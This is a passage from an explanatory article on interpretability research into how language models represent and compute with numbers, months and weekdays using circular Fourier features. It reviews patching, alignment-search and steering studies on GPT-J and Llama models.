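The circle with period 10 places 27 at (−0.309, −0.951) and 35 at (−1, 0). The identities give (0.309, 0.951), the point at 72°. Adding the two points directly gives (−1.309, −0.951), which lies at 216°, halfway between the original angles. The Pizza algorithm starts from this direction, and doubling 216° gives 432°, which is also 72°.

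The circle with period 100 gives each whole number from 0 to 99 a different position, but 61 and 63 are only 3.6° away from 62. The other circles help separate them. Suppose the model scores each candidate answer c by adding cos(2π(62 − c)/T) over the four periods T, with equal weights. Then 62 scores 4.00, while 61 and 63 score only 1.12. The next-highest score is 3.81, for 52 and 72, which match 62 exactly on three of the four circles.

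GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is ten too low 45.7% of the time and ten too high 27.9% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the step that turns the helix into an answer, where the wave with period 10 is often the strongest. They had first suspected that the model was failing to carry, but its answers were no more likely to be ten too low when the last digits added up to more than ten. A general bias toward smaller numbers may explain why low answers are more common than high ones.

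The numbers 62 and 162 also have the same position on all four circles, because 100 is a multiple of every period. The line could separate them. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found many neurons (individual units in an MLP) whose effect on the possible answers has a period of about 200, and suggest these neurons separate answers below 100 from those above.

### Which parts of GPT-J do the work

Each attention layer in GPT-J has 16 heads, which separately choose which tokens to copy information from. Kantamneni and Tegmark assign the Clock algorithm to the model's parts as follows:

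1. The tokens for a and b each hold a helix. Removing the helix's dimensions harms addition about as much as removing the whole activation.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token. Patching 20 of the model's 448 heads has 84% of the effect of patching them all, and 11 of those 20 mainly carry a and b.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b. Their outputs fit this helix better with each layer, and they affect the answer mostly through later layers.
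4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn the helix for a + b into logits.

The best evidence that the model represents the sum before it answers comes from patching the last token's activation. At some layers, patching in the nine-component helix for a + b worked better than patching in 27 principal components of the real activation.

Kantamneni and Tegmark can only infer how the MLPs produce that helix. They show that layers 14 to 18 mainly read the helices for a and b and write one for a + b. They suppose that these layers use the trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate the multiplication, and they acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods the model uses. The helix for a + b also explained less of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, and they think this model probably uses a modified algorithm.

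The roles of attention layers and MLPs may also vary between models. In the GPT-2-XL model that Zhou and colleagues studied, the attention layers handled the fast waves and the MLPs mainly handled the slow ones. In GPT-J, the MLPs work with both.

### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, but concluded that language models don't use a single algorithm for arithmetic. They took the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers of Llama 3 8B and plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. For each of the four basic operations, 91% of these 3,200 neurons matched at least one simple pattern, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180".

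On this account, the model answers "226 − 68 =" by combining many weak hints. One neuron slightly raises the logits of all answers from 150 to 180, other neurons raise the logits of answers that fit different patterns, and 158 ends up with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than it fell on other problems. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, so the mistakes didn't come from a shortage of heuristics.

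The two accounts are largely compatible. A neuron that is active for even results could be reading the circle with period 2, and one that is active between 150 and 180 could be reading a slow wave or the line. Scoring 62 on four circles also combines hints. Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features only one part of a more complex mechanism.

The accounts differ on whether the model builds a representation of the sum before it chooses an answer. A loose collection of rules doesn't need one, but the patching results suggest that GPT-J has one. The neuron patterns can't settle this, because Nikankin and colleagues count a neuron as a match if the problems that activate it most overlap sufficiently with those the rule predicts. A neuron that follows a smooth wave could pass that test too. They also chose the categories by eye and acknowledge that this may impose human ideas on the model.

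Neurons that look like separate rules can calculate an angle together. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that the model uses both to add and to count months and weekdays. They form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4, each neuron in a group contributes a vector whose length depends on its activation, and the sum of these vectors points to the angle for 22. Switching off all 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

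The group with period 2 contains just two neurons, and each fits a simple heuristic, one for odd sums and the other for even sums. When Feucht and colleagues switched off both, probability shifted from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the opposite parity.

Llama's MLPs also differ from GPT-J's in that each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream. The layer can therefore form products directly, which may matter for the Clock. In plain addition, however, both readings depend on both numbers, so a neuron isn't simply multiplying a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b.

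### How general is the helix?

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. The same peaks appeared in models that aren't transformers, in older word embeddings and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. Since a table of counts can't add, such peaks don't show that a model has a circle it can use for addition.

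To test which embeddings separate numbers by remainder, researchers trained linear probes to predict the remainder and scored them from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect. For the last digit, a transformer with 300 million parameters scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored close to 0 after training on the same text, although its peak at period 10 was larger. A peak means that the average positions of numbers with different last digits are far apart, but individual numbers may be so scattered around those averages that the groups overlap.

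Fu and colleagues argue that several studies, including those by Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, inferred too much from peaks. The criticism weakens those two studies only a little, because both also removed particular waves and measured the effect on the answers.

The usable structure depends on the training text. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random one, keeping each number's overall frequency the same, the peaks remained but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. The periods come from decimal notation. Networks trained only on sums had readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and for 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. They had none in base 16, and Fu and colleagues attribute this to 16 not being the product of two factors with no common divisor.

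Researchers have read remainders for 2, 5 and 10 from models with up to 671 billion parameters, but Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the full helix in only three models and on numbers up to 99. GPT-J's activations change abruptly at 100, so the model may represent three-digit numbers differently. Models that split numbers into separate digits, such as Gemma 2 9B, also need a way to combine them. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites work by Baeumel and colleagues in which models used separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when a three-digit number was a single token. A circle with period 10 could represent the units digit, but the Clock, as Kantamneni and Tegmark describe it, has no separate circuit for the tens.

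### What the label "numbers" leaves out

Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a formula to the input of each important neuron in GPT-J. It adds straight-line terms to waves of the form

c cos(2π(t − d)/T)

where T is the period, d is the phase (the value at which the wave peaks), c is the size of the wave, and t is a, b or a + b. The label "numbers" gives none of these.

If t is a + b, a neuron that follows a single wave with period 10 and phase 2 peaks at 27 + 35 and at every other sum ending in 2. If t is a, the neuron peaks whenever the first number ends in 2, and it is at its lowest point for 27 + 35. With a period of 5, the neuron that follows a + b would also peak at sums ending in 7. The period, the phase and t are enough to describe any of these neurons in a short phrase, such as "active when the sum ends in 2".

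The operation is harder to include in a label because it isn't a property of the number representations alone. Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that both place numbers on circles, but one multiplies coordinates and the other averages points. An equation can express either operation, but choosing the right one took experiments on how each network responds to pairs of numbers.

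## Does a model work out dates by moving around the circle?

A language model that stores the months in a ring could work out which month comes six months after August by rotating around the ring. If January is month 1 and month m lies at 30m degrees, August is at 240°. Six months is half a turn, and adding 180° gives 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or February. Small networks trained on modular addition combine angles in this way, but the patching experiments on weekdays and months did not establish whether larger models do.

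Feucht and colleagues tested the rotation hypothesis in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, and gave it plain sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. In the date and time questions, the number to add (the offset) ranged from one to twice the length of the cycle. The last two columns of the table separate questions whose sum stays within one cycle, such as three months after June (6 + 3 = 9), from those whose sum goes past the end, such as three months after November (11 + 3 = 14).

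| Task | Questions | Correct | Correct within one cycle | Correct past the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |
| Addition | 10,000 | 97.2% | – | – |

If a model worked out dates by rotating around the circle, it should be equally accurate on four months after November and four months after January, because both take the same turn. Llama was much less accurate on questions that pass December. Large offsets explain some of this gap, because they always pass December, but the gap remains when they are excluded. With offsets of up to twelve months, Llama's overall accuracy was 82%, which works out to about two thirds on the questions that pass December and 100% on the rest.

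However, accuracy is weak evidence about a mechanism, and it depends heavily on wording. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered only 19% of questions about the month in which a pregnant woman would give birth. The older Llama 3 8B made only one mistake on the month questions of Engels and colleagues, who worded the task differently and counted the highest-scoring month as the answer.

### Swapping one quantity at a time

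Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to study how Llama combines a month with an offset. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* to compare a network with a proposed algorithm. The researcher first draws the algorithm as a diagram of named quantities, which for the calendar questions are the starting month, the offset and the answer.

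The diagram predicts what should happen when one quantity changes and the others stay the same. For example, replacing the starting month in "one month after July" with the one from "three months after January" should produce February. Replacing only the offset should produce October, and replacing the answer itself should produce April. An interchange intervention makes the same replacement inside the network by patching the part of the activation that supposedly holds the quantity.

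That part is hard to find. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, and there may be no single number that represents the month. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20°, so each of its two hidden units mixes both inputs. Swapping one unit gives wrong results, but rotating the activation back by 20°, swapping one of the new coordinates and then undoing the rotation gives the right result every time.

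Distributed alignment search learns a suitable set of directions by gradient descent. Let h₀ be the activation from the original question and h₁ the activation from the other one. The intervention replaces h₀ with

h = h₀ + R(Rᵀh₁ − Rᵀh₀)

where R has k perpendicular columns of length one. This copies the k coordinates along those columns from h₁ and leaves everything perpendicular to them alone. Training adjusts R, but never the model, until the model's outputs after each swap match the diagram's predictions as closely as possible. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. A perfect score for every quantity means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and in the diagram, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains.

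A search this flexible can mislead. Geiger and colleagues also ran it on untrained networks that performed at chance. The search failed on small networks, but its score rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. In another experiment, on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, they found a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between two words. A second search split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, so the network had stored both words but not yet compared them.

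### Layer 18

Feucht and colleagues trained a separate R for each task, quantity and layer, using 3,584 pairs of questions that Llama answers correctly, and tested it on 512 other pairs. They allowed up to eight dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and addition. They looked at the last token of the question, where earlier patching had shown that Llama brings the information together. The offset arrives there at layer 15, and the starting day or month arrives by about layer 18.

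The scores change abruptly at the layer 18 MLP. The first two columns of scores below come from just before that MLP, and the last comes from just after it.

| Task | Starting value | Offset | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the score for the starting month falls by about 80 points. This makes it unlikely that the "answer" subspace just stores the month and the offset side by side, as the language model in Geiger's experiment did with its two words. In ordinary addition problems, the two numbers were already hard to swap separately before the MLP, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama has partly combined them by then.

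If Llama worked out the month by moving around a circle, its answer should appear on a 12-point circle at layer 18. Feucht and colleagues looked for this circle in the top five principal components, using the same kind of probe as Engels and colleagues. On the token for the month itself, they found the circle throughout the model. On the last token, they found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer could already be swapped. A circle could still exist at layer 18 in directions with little variance, where this probe would miss it. Patching between different tasks gives better evidence about what Llama represents at that layer.

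### From August to 14 to February

Feucht and colleagues proposed that Llama treats August as 8, adds six to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. If so, the activation for "six months after August" should contain the same information at layer 18 as the activation for "6 + 8 =". They tested this by moving activations between the two tasks, replacing only the components along the directions that the search had found for the tasks' answers.

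The researchers patched a sum such as 6 + 8 into an unrelated month question. Llama should then answer "February", the 14th month counting from January. At layer 18, the patch produced the predicted month, day or hour at least 40% of the time in each task, and for months it did about as well as Llama does without any intervention. It didn't make Llama answer a month question with the number 14. The later layers evidently convert a sum from ordinary arithmetic into a month.

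In the other direction, they patched month questions into sums. Patching in "six months after August" should make Llama complete an unrelated sum with 14 (6 + 8). More than 60% of these patches produced the predicted number, and none produced a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums gave different numbers. For example, questions that sum to 3 and to 15 both have the answer March, but patching them into addition produced 3 and 15 respectively. A position on a 12-point circle could not have carried this difference, because 3 and 15 fall on the same point.

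The same experiment helps explain Llama's mistakes. Llama gives the wrong answer for "twenty months after October", which has a sum of 30 and should give June. When the researchers patched questions that Llama had answered incorrectly into addition problems, Llama gave the correct sum in 63% of cases. So for many of these questions, Llama adds correctly but fails to convert the sum to a month. This fits its accuracy, which falls from 100% for sums up to 12 to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums from 25 to 36.

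Patching "six months after August" into a sum raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and sometimes made 114 the more likely of the two. Feucht and colleagues call this an echo, and the figure of more than 60% includes echoes as successes. They suggest that Llama doesn't represent a hundreds digit for calendar questions because they never require one.

The results for weekdays are less clear. Patching them into addition gave sums that were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In a different experiment, the results were most consistent with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers think this may be because weekdays, unlike months, have no standard numbering, but they acknowledge that they don't understand how Llama numbers the days.

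### Why 2 and 14 look different, and 4 and 14 look alike

Llama represents these sums with Fourier features whose periods suit decimal arithmetic rather than the calendar. On the circle with period 5, August (8) is at 216° and six is at 72°, which add up to 288°, the position of 14. On the circle with period 10, the angles are 288° and 216°, which add up to 504°. Subtracting a full turn gives 144°, which is again the position of 14. The next table gives the positions of three possible sums on these circles, with the calendar circle for comparison.

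| Period | Sum of 2 (February) | Sum of 14 (February) | Sum of 4 (April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (calendar) | 60° | 60° | 120° |
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 288° | 288° |
| 10 | 72° | 144° | 144° |
| 20 | 36° | 252° | 72° |
| 50 | 14.4° | 100.8° | 28.8° |

On the calendar circle, 2 and 14 have the same position because both stand for February. The circle with period 2 doesn't separate them either, since both are even, but they are 144° apart on the circle with period 5 and 72° apart on the one with period 10. The later layers therefore have to learn to map two different patterns to the same month.

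Conversely, the sums 4 and 14 name different months but have the same position on all three short circles, as do any two numbers with the same last digit. Llama must have some way of telling such pairs apart, because it correctly answers every month question with a sum of up to 12, including those with sums of 2 (February) and 12 (December).

The circles with periods 20 and 50 could separate 4 from 14, which are on opposite sides of the period-20 circle. Feucht and colleagues include both circles when they manipulate month questions, but their evidence that Llama relies on them there is mixed. They report in an appendix that most tasks' answer subspaces overlap with the directions for periods up to 50, but in a figure caption in the same appendix, they limit significant overlap for months and weekdays to periods of 10 or less. They also suspect that their search missed some neurons with long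 periods.

The echo that the researchers saw at 114 indirectly supports the longer circles. Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 return to the same positions together every 10 steps, so if Llama had only those, a patched 14 should also raise 24 and 34. Adding periods 20 and 50 makes the pattern repeat every 100 steps, which matches the echo. A circle for the tens digit could also explain it. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found a separate circle for each decimal digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, although it studied numbers in arithmetic and not sums of months.

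For weekdays, Feucht and colleagues use only the periods 2, 5 and 10, and they acknowledge that these would not distinguish 6 from 16. But two sums that differ by ten always correspond to different weekdays, and Llama correctly answers 88% of weekday questions with sums from 8 to 14. Their account doesn't identify what distinguishes, for example, 14 from 4 in these questions.

The researchers also changed the phases directly. They trained probes on plain addition to find the sine and cosine directions for each period, then used those directions on calendar questions. For "four months after March", the sum is 7. To change it to 6, they moved the activation to the angle 360° × 6/T on the circle for each period T, which should make Llama answer "June". Averaged over all questions, this mostly worked for months, weekdays and hours. This is good evidence that the directions matter, because the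 probes were never trained on calendar questions.

To steer the model's answers, Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge each circle to ten times its natural radius. The results also varied between questions. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but hardly at all on "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues take this as a sign that these features alone may not fully override what later layers compute. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the same work by Goodfire, the research company where it was done, argues that the steering proves these circles are "real computational objects", but its footnote about the enlarged circles says that the story is incomplete.

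### The same neurons for months and sums

The tasks also share neurons in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues chose the 28 neurons there that Llama uses for addition by measuring how much of each neuron's output lies in the answer subspace for addition, with a threshold they set by eye. Applying the same threshold to the other tasks gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these except one hours neuron were among the 28.

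Switching off the 28 neurons reduced Llama's accuracy from 81% to 37% on month questions with offsets of up to twelve. Reversing the sign of their activations reduced it to 15%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer's MLP left it at 78%. The 28 neurons therefore account for most of this MLP's contribution to answering month questions. Without them, Llama still scored well above the 8% expected from guessing, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

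Neuron 8409, which has period 10, has nearly the same activation pattern across the three calendar and clock tasks. It responds similarly to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June" because both add up to 13. Someone who examined this neuron only on text about months might label it with a group of months. That label would fit those examples but wouldn't show that the neuron's activation depends on the last digit of a sum, for hours as well as months.

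Each of these neurons multiplies two readings of the residual stream, and calendar questions also show more clearly than plain addition how this could combine two values. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the offset. For instance, one reading of neuron 8887 is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other is active when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Adding angles requires products of this kind, and Feucht and colleagues hypothesize that the split helps Llama form them.

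### A circle that is present and a circle that is used

A shape is present at some layer and token if researchers can recover it from the activations there. To show that a model uses the shape in a particular step, they also have to change an activation's position on the shape and find that the step's result changes as predicted. Llama 3.1 8B has a circle of months on the token for the starting month, but the addition at layer 18 happens on the last token and uses circles with other periods.

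Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, cite the study as evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without computing with that circle. This is a fair description of the addition step, but the circle is still relevant to the task. Engels and colleagues could change a model's answer by moving the starting day or month around its circle, as long as they did so before the model copied that information to the last token. Together, the two studies suggest that Llama can get the starting month from the circle, and that it then does the addition using another representation.

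Neither study traces the step that must turn August into 8. A weighted sum of the two coordinates on a 12-point circle can only produce waves that repeat every 12 months. If Llama starts from that circle alone, it needs a nonlinear operation, such as an MLP, to produce waves with periods of 5 and 10. Llama could also store the month's number elsewhere in the activation from the start, which the earlier patching experiments did not rule out.

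The calendar circle reappears in the model's late layers. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the possible answers to similar questions formed a loop in calendar order. Moving an activation along this loop changed which month or day Llama gave as its answer. Llama has already done the addition by that layer, so the experiment shows that the circle affects the choice of answer, but it does not show that Llama adds by rotating. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the layers in between convert 14 to February.

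"Month of the year" is therefore a good label for what the starting token represents and for the circle of answers in the late layers. It would be misleading at layer 18, where the activation differs between 2 and 14 and Llama can turn it into either a month or a number. A description of that step would have to mention a running total, its decimal periods and the later conversion to a month. So far it would apply only to Llama 3.1 8B and to questions that count forward. The researchers did not test questions such as "four months before July" or ask how many months separate two dates.

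## Does the space between Monday and Tuesday mean anything?

The formula for the weekday circle puts Monday at d = 0 and Tuesday at d = 1, but it also gives a position for d = 0.5, at 25.7°. If the representation is a circle, that position should stand for something, such as midnight between the two days. If it is only seven points in a ring, the model never uses that position. Calling it a circle is therefore the stronger claim, and someone who relies on it might steer a model to a position with no meaning.

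Gupta and colleagues call this claim the continuous manifold assumption. Researchers can test it by checking whether ordinary text produces activations between the days, and whether the model's output changes gradually as they move an activation from one day to the next. They also have to check what the intermediate outputs represent. If the model gives Monday and Tuesday a 50% probability each at the halfway point, the output may be changing smoothly, but it represents a mixture of two days rather than a time between them.

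### The case for a continuous circle

In most of the text that Engels and colleagues examined, the weekday activations formed seven clusters with nothing between them. To look for intermediate points, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane of the weekday circle. The early version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the late version lay closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. This order is chronological, but the plot doesn't show whether the model uses these shifts to represent the time. Their patching experiments don't show this either, because the researchers recorded only the highest-scoring day at each point in the plane, so a gradual change from one day to the next would look the same as a sudden one.

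In May 2026, Wurgaft and colleagues published more detailed evidence from questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's layer 28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve, called a cubic spline, through the seven averages. They then did the same for the model's outputs. Each output was a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together, and the distance between two lists p and q was

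d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

This is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists that don't overlap. The outputs also formed a loop in calendar order, because the model gave most of the probability to one day and most of the rest to its neighbours.

The table compares the two curves for weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. The first two columns show how well distances between activations correlate with distances along the output curve. The last two show the outputs' total deviation from that curve when the researchers steered the model from one value to another (lower is closer).

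| Task | Correlation, along the activation curve | Correlation, in a straight line | Straying, steering along the curve | Straying, steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlation of 0.99 is less informative than it looks because it compares distances between the days themselves. Any two loops with seven evenly spaced days in the same order would have a correlation of 1, whatever lay between the days.

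The steering experiment does test the space between the days. Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations from one day's average to another's in 50 steps. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted to Tuesday and then Wednesday on the way. When they followed a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which they call teleportation. They also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

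These results are good evidence that steering around the ring works better than steering across it, but weaker evidence about neighbouring days, where the two paths almost coincide. On a circle with a radius of 1, the midpoints of the curve and the straight line from Monday to Tuesday are only 0.1 apart. The output curve is also an interpolation between seven averages, so an output that stays close to it doesn't have to resemble anything the model produces without steering.

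Bhalla and colleagues steered the same model with temperature and colour, which do have values in between. They gave it 150 sentences such as "Today it's 50 degrees Fahrenheit outside", divided the temperatures into five to ten ranges and averaged the layer 19 activations for each range. They then moved the activation for one sentence through these averages in small steps. After each step, they recorded how likely the model was to continue ", which is" with each of seven words, from "freezing" to "burning". They did the same with about 900 hex codes, which specify colours on web pages, and seven colour names from "red" to "purple".

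In both cases, the probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order. The paper shows this in plots but doesn't quantify the smoothness. The in-between points are easier to interpret than those between weekdays, because there are real temperatures between any two of the averages and real colours between red and orange. A gradual change from "cold" to "chilly" is therefore consistent with an intermediate temperature, although we can't tell from seven words how precisely the model represents it.

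### Seven regions of low sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues published the case against a continuous weekday circle in October 2026. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and fitted the same kind of curve as Wurgaft and colleagues, but they mainly used plain sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Questions about weekdays push the model to answer with one of seven words, which might make the representation look discrete. In Llama, the seven day names together had 73.9% of the probability after the questions and 2.1% at the end of the plain sentences.

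They steered at layer 2, on the token for the day, by replacing the activation a with

a + σ(u) − c

where c is the average activation for the day in the sentence and σ(u) is the point at position u on the curve. This moves the activation around the ring but keeps the other information in it. They then measured what happened to the output and to the layer 28 activation at the end of the sentence. Equal steps around the ring had unequal effects. Near each day, almost nothing changed, and between days the output and the later activation changed quickly. The contrast between the two grew from layer to layer, so it doesn't arise only when the model converts its final activation into words.

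The researchers also measured sensitivity at points throughout the plane. They computed the Jacobian, which records how much each number in the layer 28 activation changes when each number in the layer 2 activation changes slightly. They then took the square root of the sum of its squared entries as a single measure of sensitivity in all directions. Earlier studies had found that activations from real inputs often lie in regions where this measure is low. Gupta and colleagues found seven such regions, one at each day, extending outward like the spokes of a wheel. The next table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them.

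| Model | Moving around the ring | Moving toward or away from the centre | Moving in a random direction off the ring | All directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The large ratios for movement around the ring are another way of measuring the steps. The ratios for all directions are the better test of whether points between days differ from real activations. By that test, the difference is modest in Llama and Mistral and almost absent in GPT-2 XL.

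Gupta and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in this evidence. Steering changes the logits for day names a lot even when those words are very unlikely, so the seven regions might just reflect the seven words. When they removed the day names from the output, the pattern became much weaker but didn't disappear. The tokens that followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not day names, and their output vectors were no more similar to the day names' vectors than those of random tokens. The researchers also say that nobody yet understands what causes regions of low sensitivity or whether they reliably mark real activations. The spline may also be the wrong path, since a different curve through the same seven averages might pass through less sensitive regions, though anyone who steers a model along a fitted curve faces the same problem.

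### Is midnight between two days?

Llama stores the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday ring, even though time of day is the most natural meaning for the space between weekdays. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "It was 3 pm on Monday.", varying the hour and the day. In Llama's activations on the day token, the first principal component mostly represented the hour, and the weekday ring lay in the plane of the second and third. The direction for the hour was at 88° to that plane, which is nearly perpendicular.

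A small part of the variation did lie in the plane, in the direction Engels and colleagues had reported. Early hours shifted the activation toward the previous day and late hours toward the next. The largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were about 44° to 60° apart. If the angle advanced steadily with the hour and each day's average marked noon, midnight would be 22° to 30° from that average. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

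The researchers then checked whether the model uses these shifts. They took unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour Llama predicted over 625 ways of writing a time. Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. For comparison, they took the direction from early to late hours and removed the part along the ring. A move of the same size along what remained made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama therefore has a usable representation of the time of day in these sentences, but the position between two weekdays isn't part of it.

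### Is an uncertain day between two days?

A point between Monday and Tuesday could also mean that the day is uncertain. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the pair of days, their order and how strongly the sentence favoured one day over the other, and recorded Llama's layer 28 activation at the end of each sentence.

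Uncertainty mainly changed an activation's distance from the centre. As a sentence became less definite, its activation moved inward along the spoke of one of the two days. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations lay on that day's spoke instead. At an even split, activations were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than in definite sentences, but their angles were no farther from the nearest day. Averaging all the sentences would have hidden this, because the average of a group near Monday and a group near Thursday lies between them, where there are few points. The same pattern appeared with other wordings, including stated odds and percentages.

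For neighbouring days, however, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly, so the result is clearer for Monday and Thursday than for Monday and Tuesday.

### Weekdays in ordinary text

The space between weekdays could mean something other than time or uncertainty, so Gupta and colleagues also looked at text they hadn't written. They took 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, and recorded Llama's layer 28 activation on the last token. They used a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and plotted the rest on that plane.

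Each day's activations typically lay 0.65 times the ring's radius from their average, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. Many activations must have fallen between two days, which at first seems to support a continuous circle. To find out why they were so scattered, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the points formed seven separate clusters.

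The text before a weekday thus moves all seven days together, mostly without rotating them. An excerpt's activation can land between Monday and Tuesday because the whole ring has shifted, and this shift gives no information about the day. This conclusion relies on treating an activation as the sum of a term for the day and a term for the context. The small scatter left after the subtraction suggests that such a sum describes these activations fairly well.

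### Why the answer depends on the layer

Gupta and colleagues attribute the smooth changes in Wurgaft and colleagues' results to steering at layer 28 of a 32-layer model, where a change in the activation affects the logits fairly directly. At such a late layer, moving in a straight line from the average activation for "Monday" to the average for an unrelated word would probably also shift the probability gradually from one word to the other. An activation changed at layer 2 passes through many more layers, which can enlarge some differences and suppress others.

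Two experiments tested this explanation on the same kind of weekday question. Steering the starting day at layer 2 changed the answer in steps, while steering the answer at layer 28 changed it smoothly. The experiments differ in target as well as layer. The first moves the day in the question, and the second moves the day in the answer, after the model has done its base-10 addition. Steering the starting day gave the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22. Steering the answer had no effect before layer 18 but worked 83% of the time by layer 31.

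The steps can't all come from the addition, since they also appear in plain sentences about missed trains. The model might have only seven weekday states from the start, or layer 2 might hold a continuous position that later layers effectively round to the nearest day. The steps grow from layer to layer, which is compatible with both explanations. The main evidence against a meaningful in-between position in the first layers is that Gupta and colleagues found nothing that uses it, but they tested only a few candidates.

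They also chose a concept that has seven values, which they say may make it especially likely to look discrete.

### A quantity with real values in between

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) examines a quantity that varies continuously. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers call this the model's belief about μ and σ, and they can check it exactly because they chose both values.

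They recorded activations on the commas, where the model predicts the next number. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700, in steps of 50, formed a smooth curve. With the mean fixed at 500, the activations for standard deviations from 20 to 200 formed another curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. Similar shapes appeared in other models from the Llama, OLMo and LFM families. Unlike the weekday ring, these curves can be checked at any point, because researchers can generate a list with a mean of 325 as easily as one with a mean of 300.

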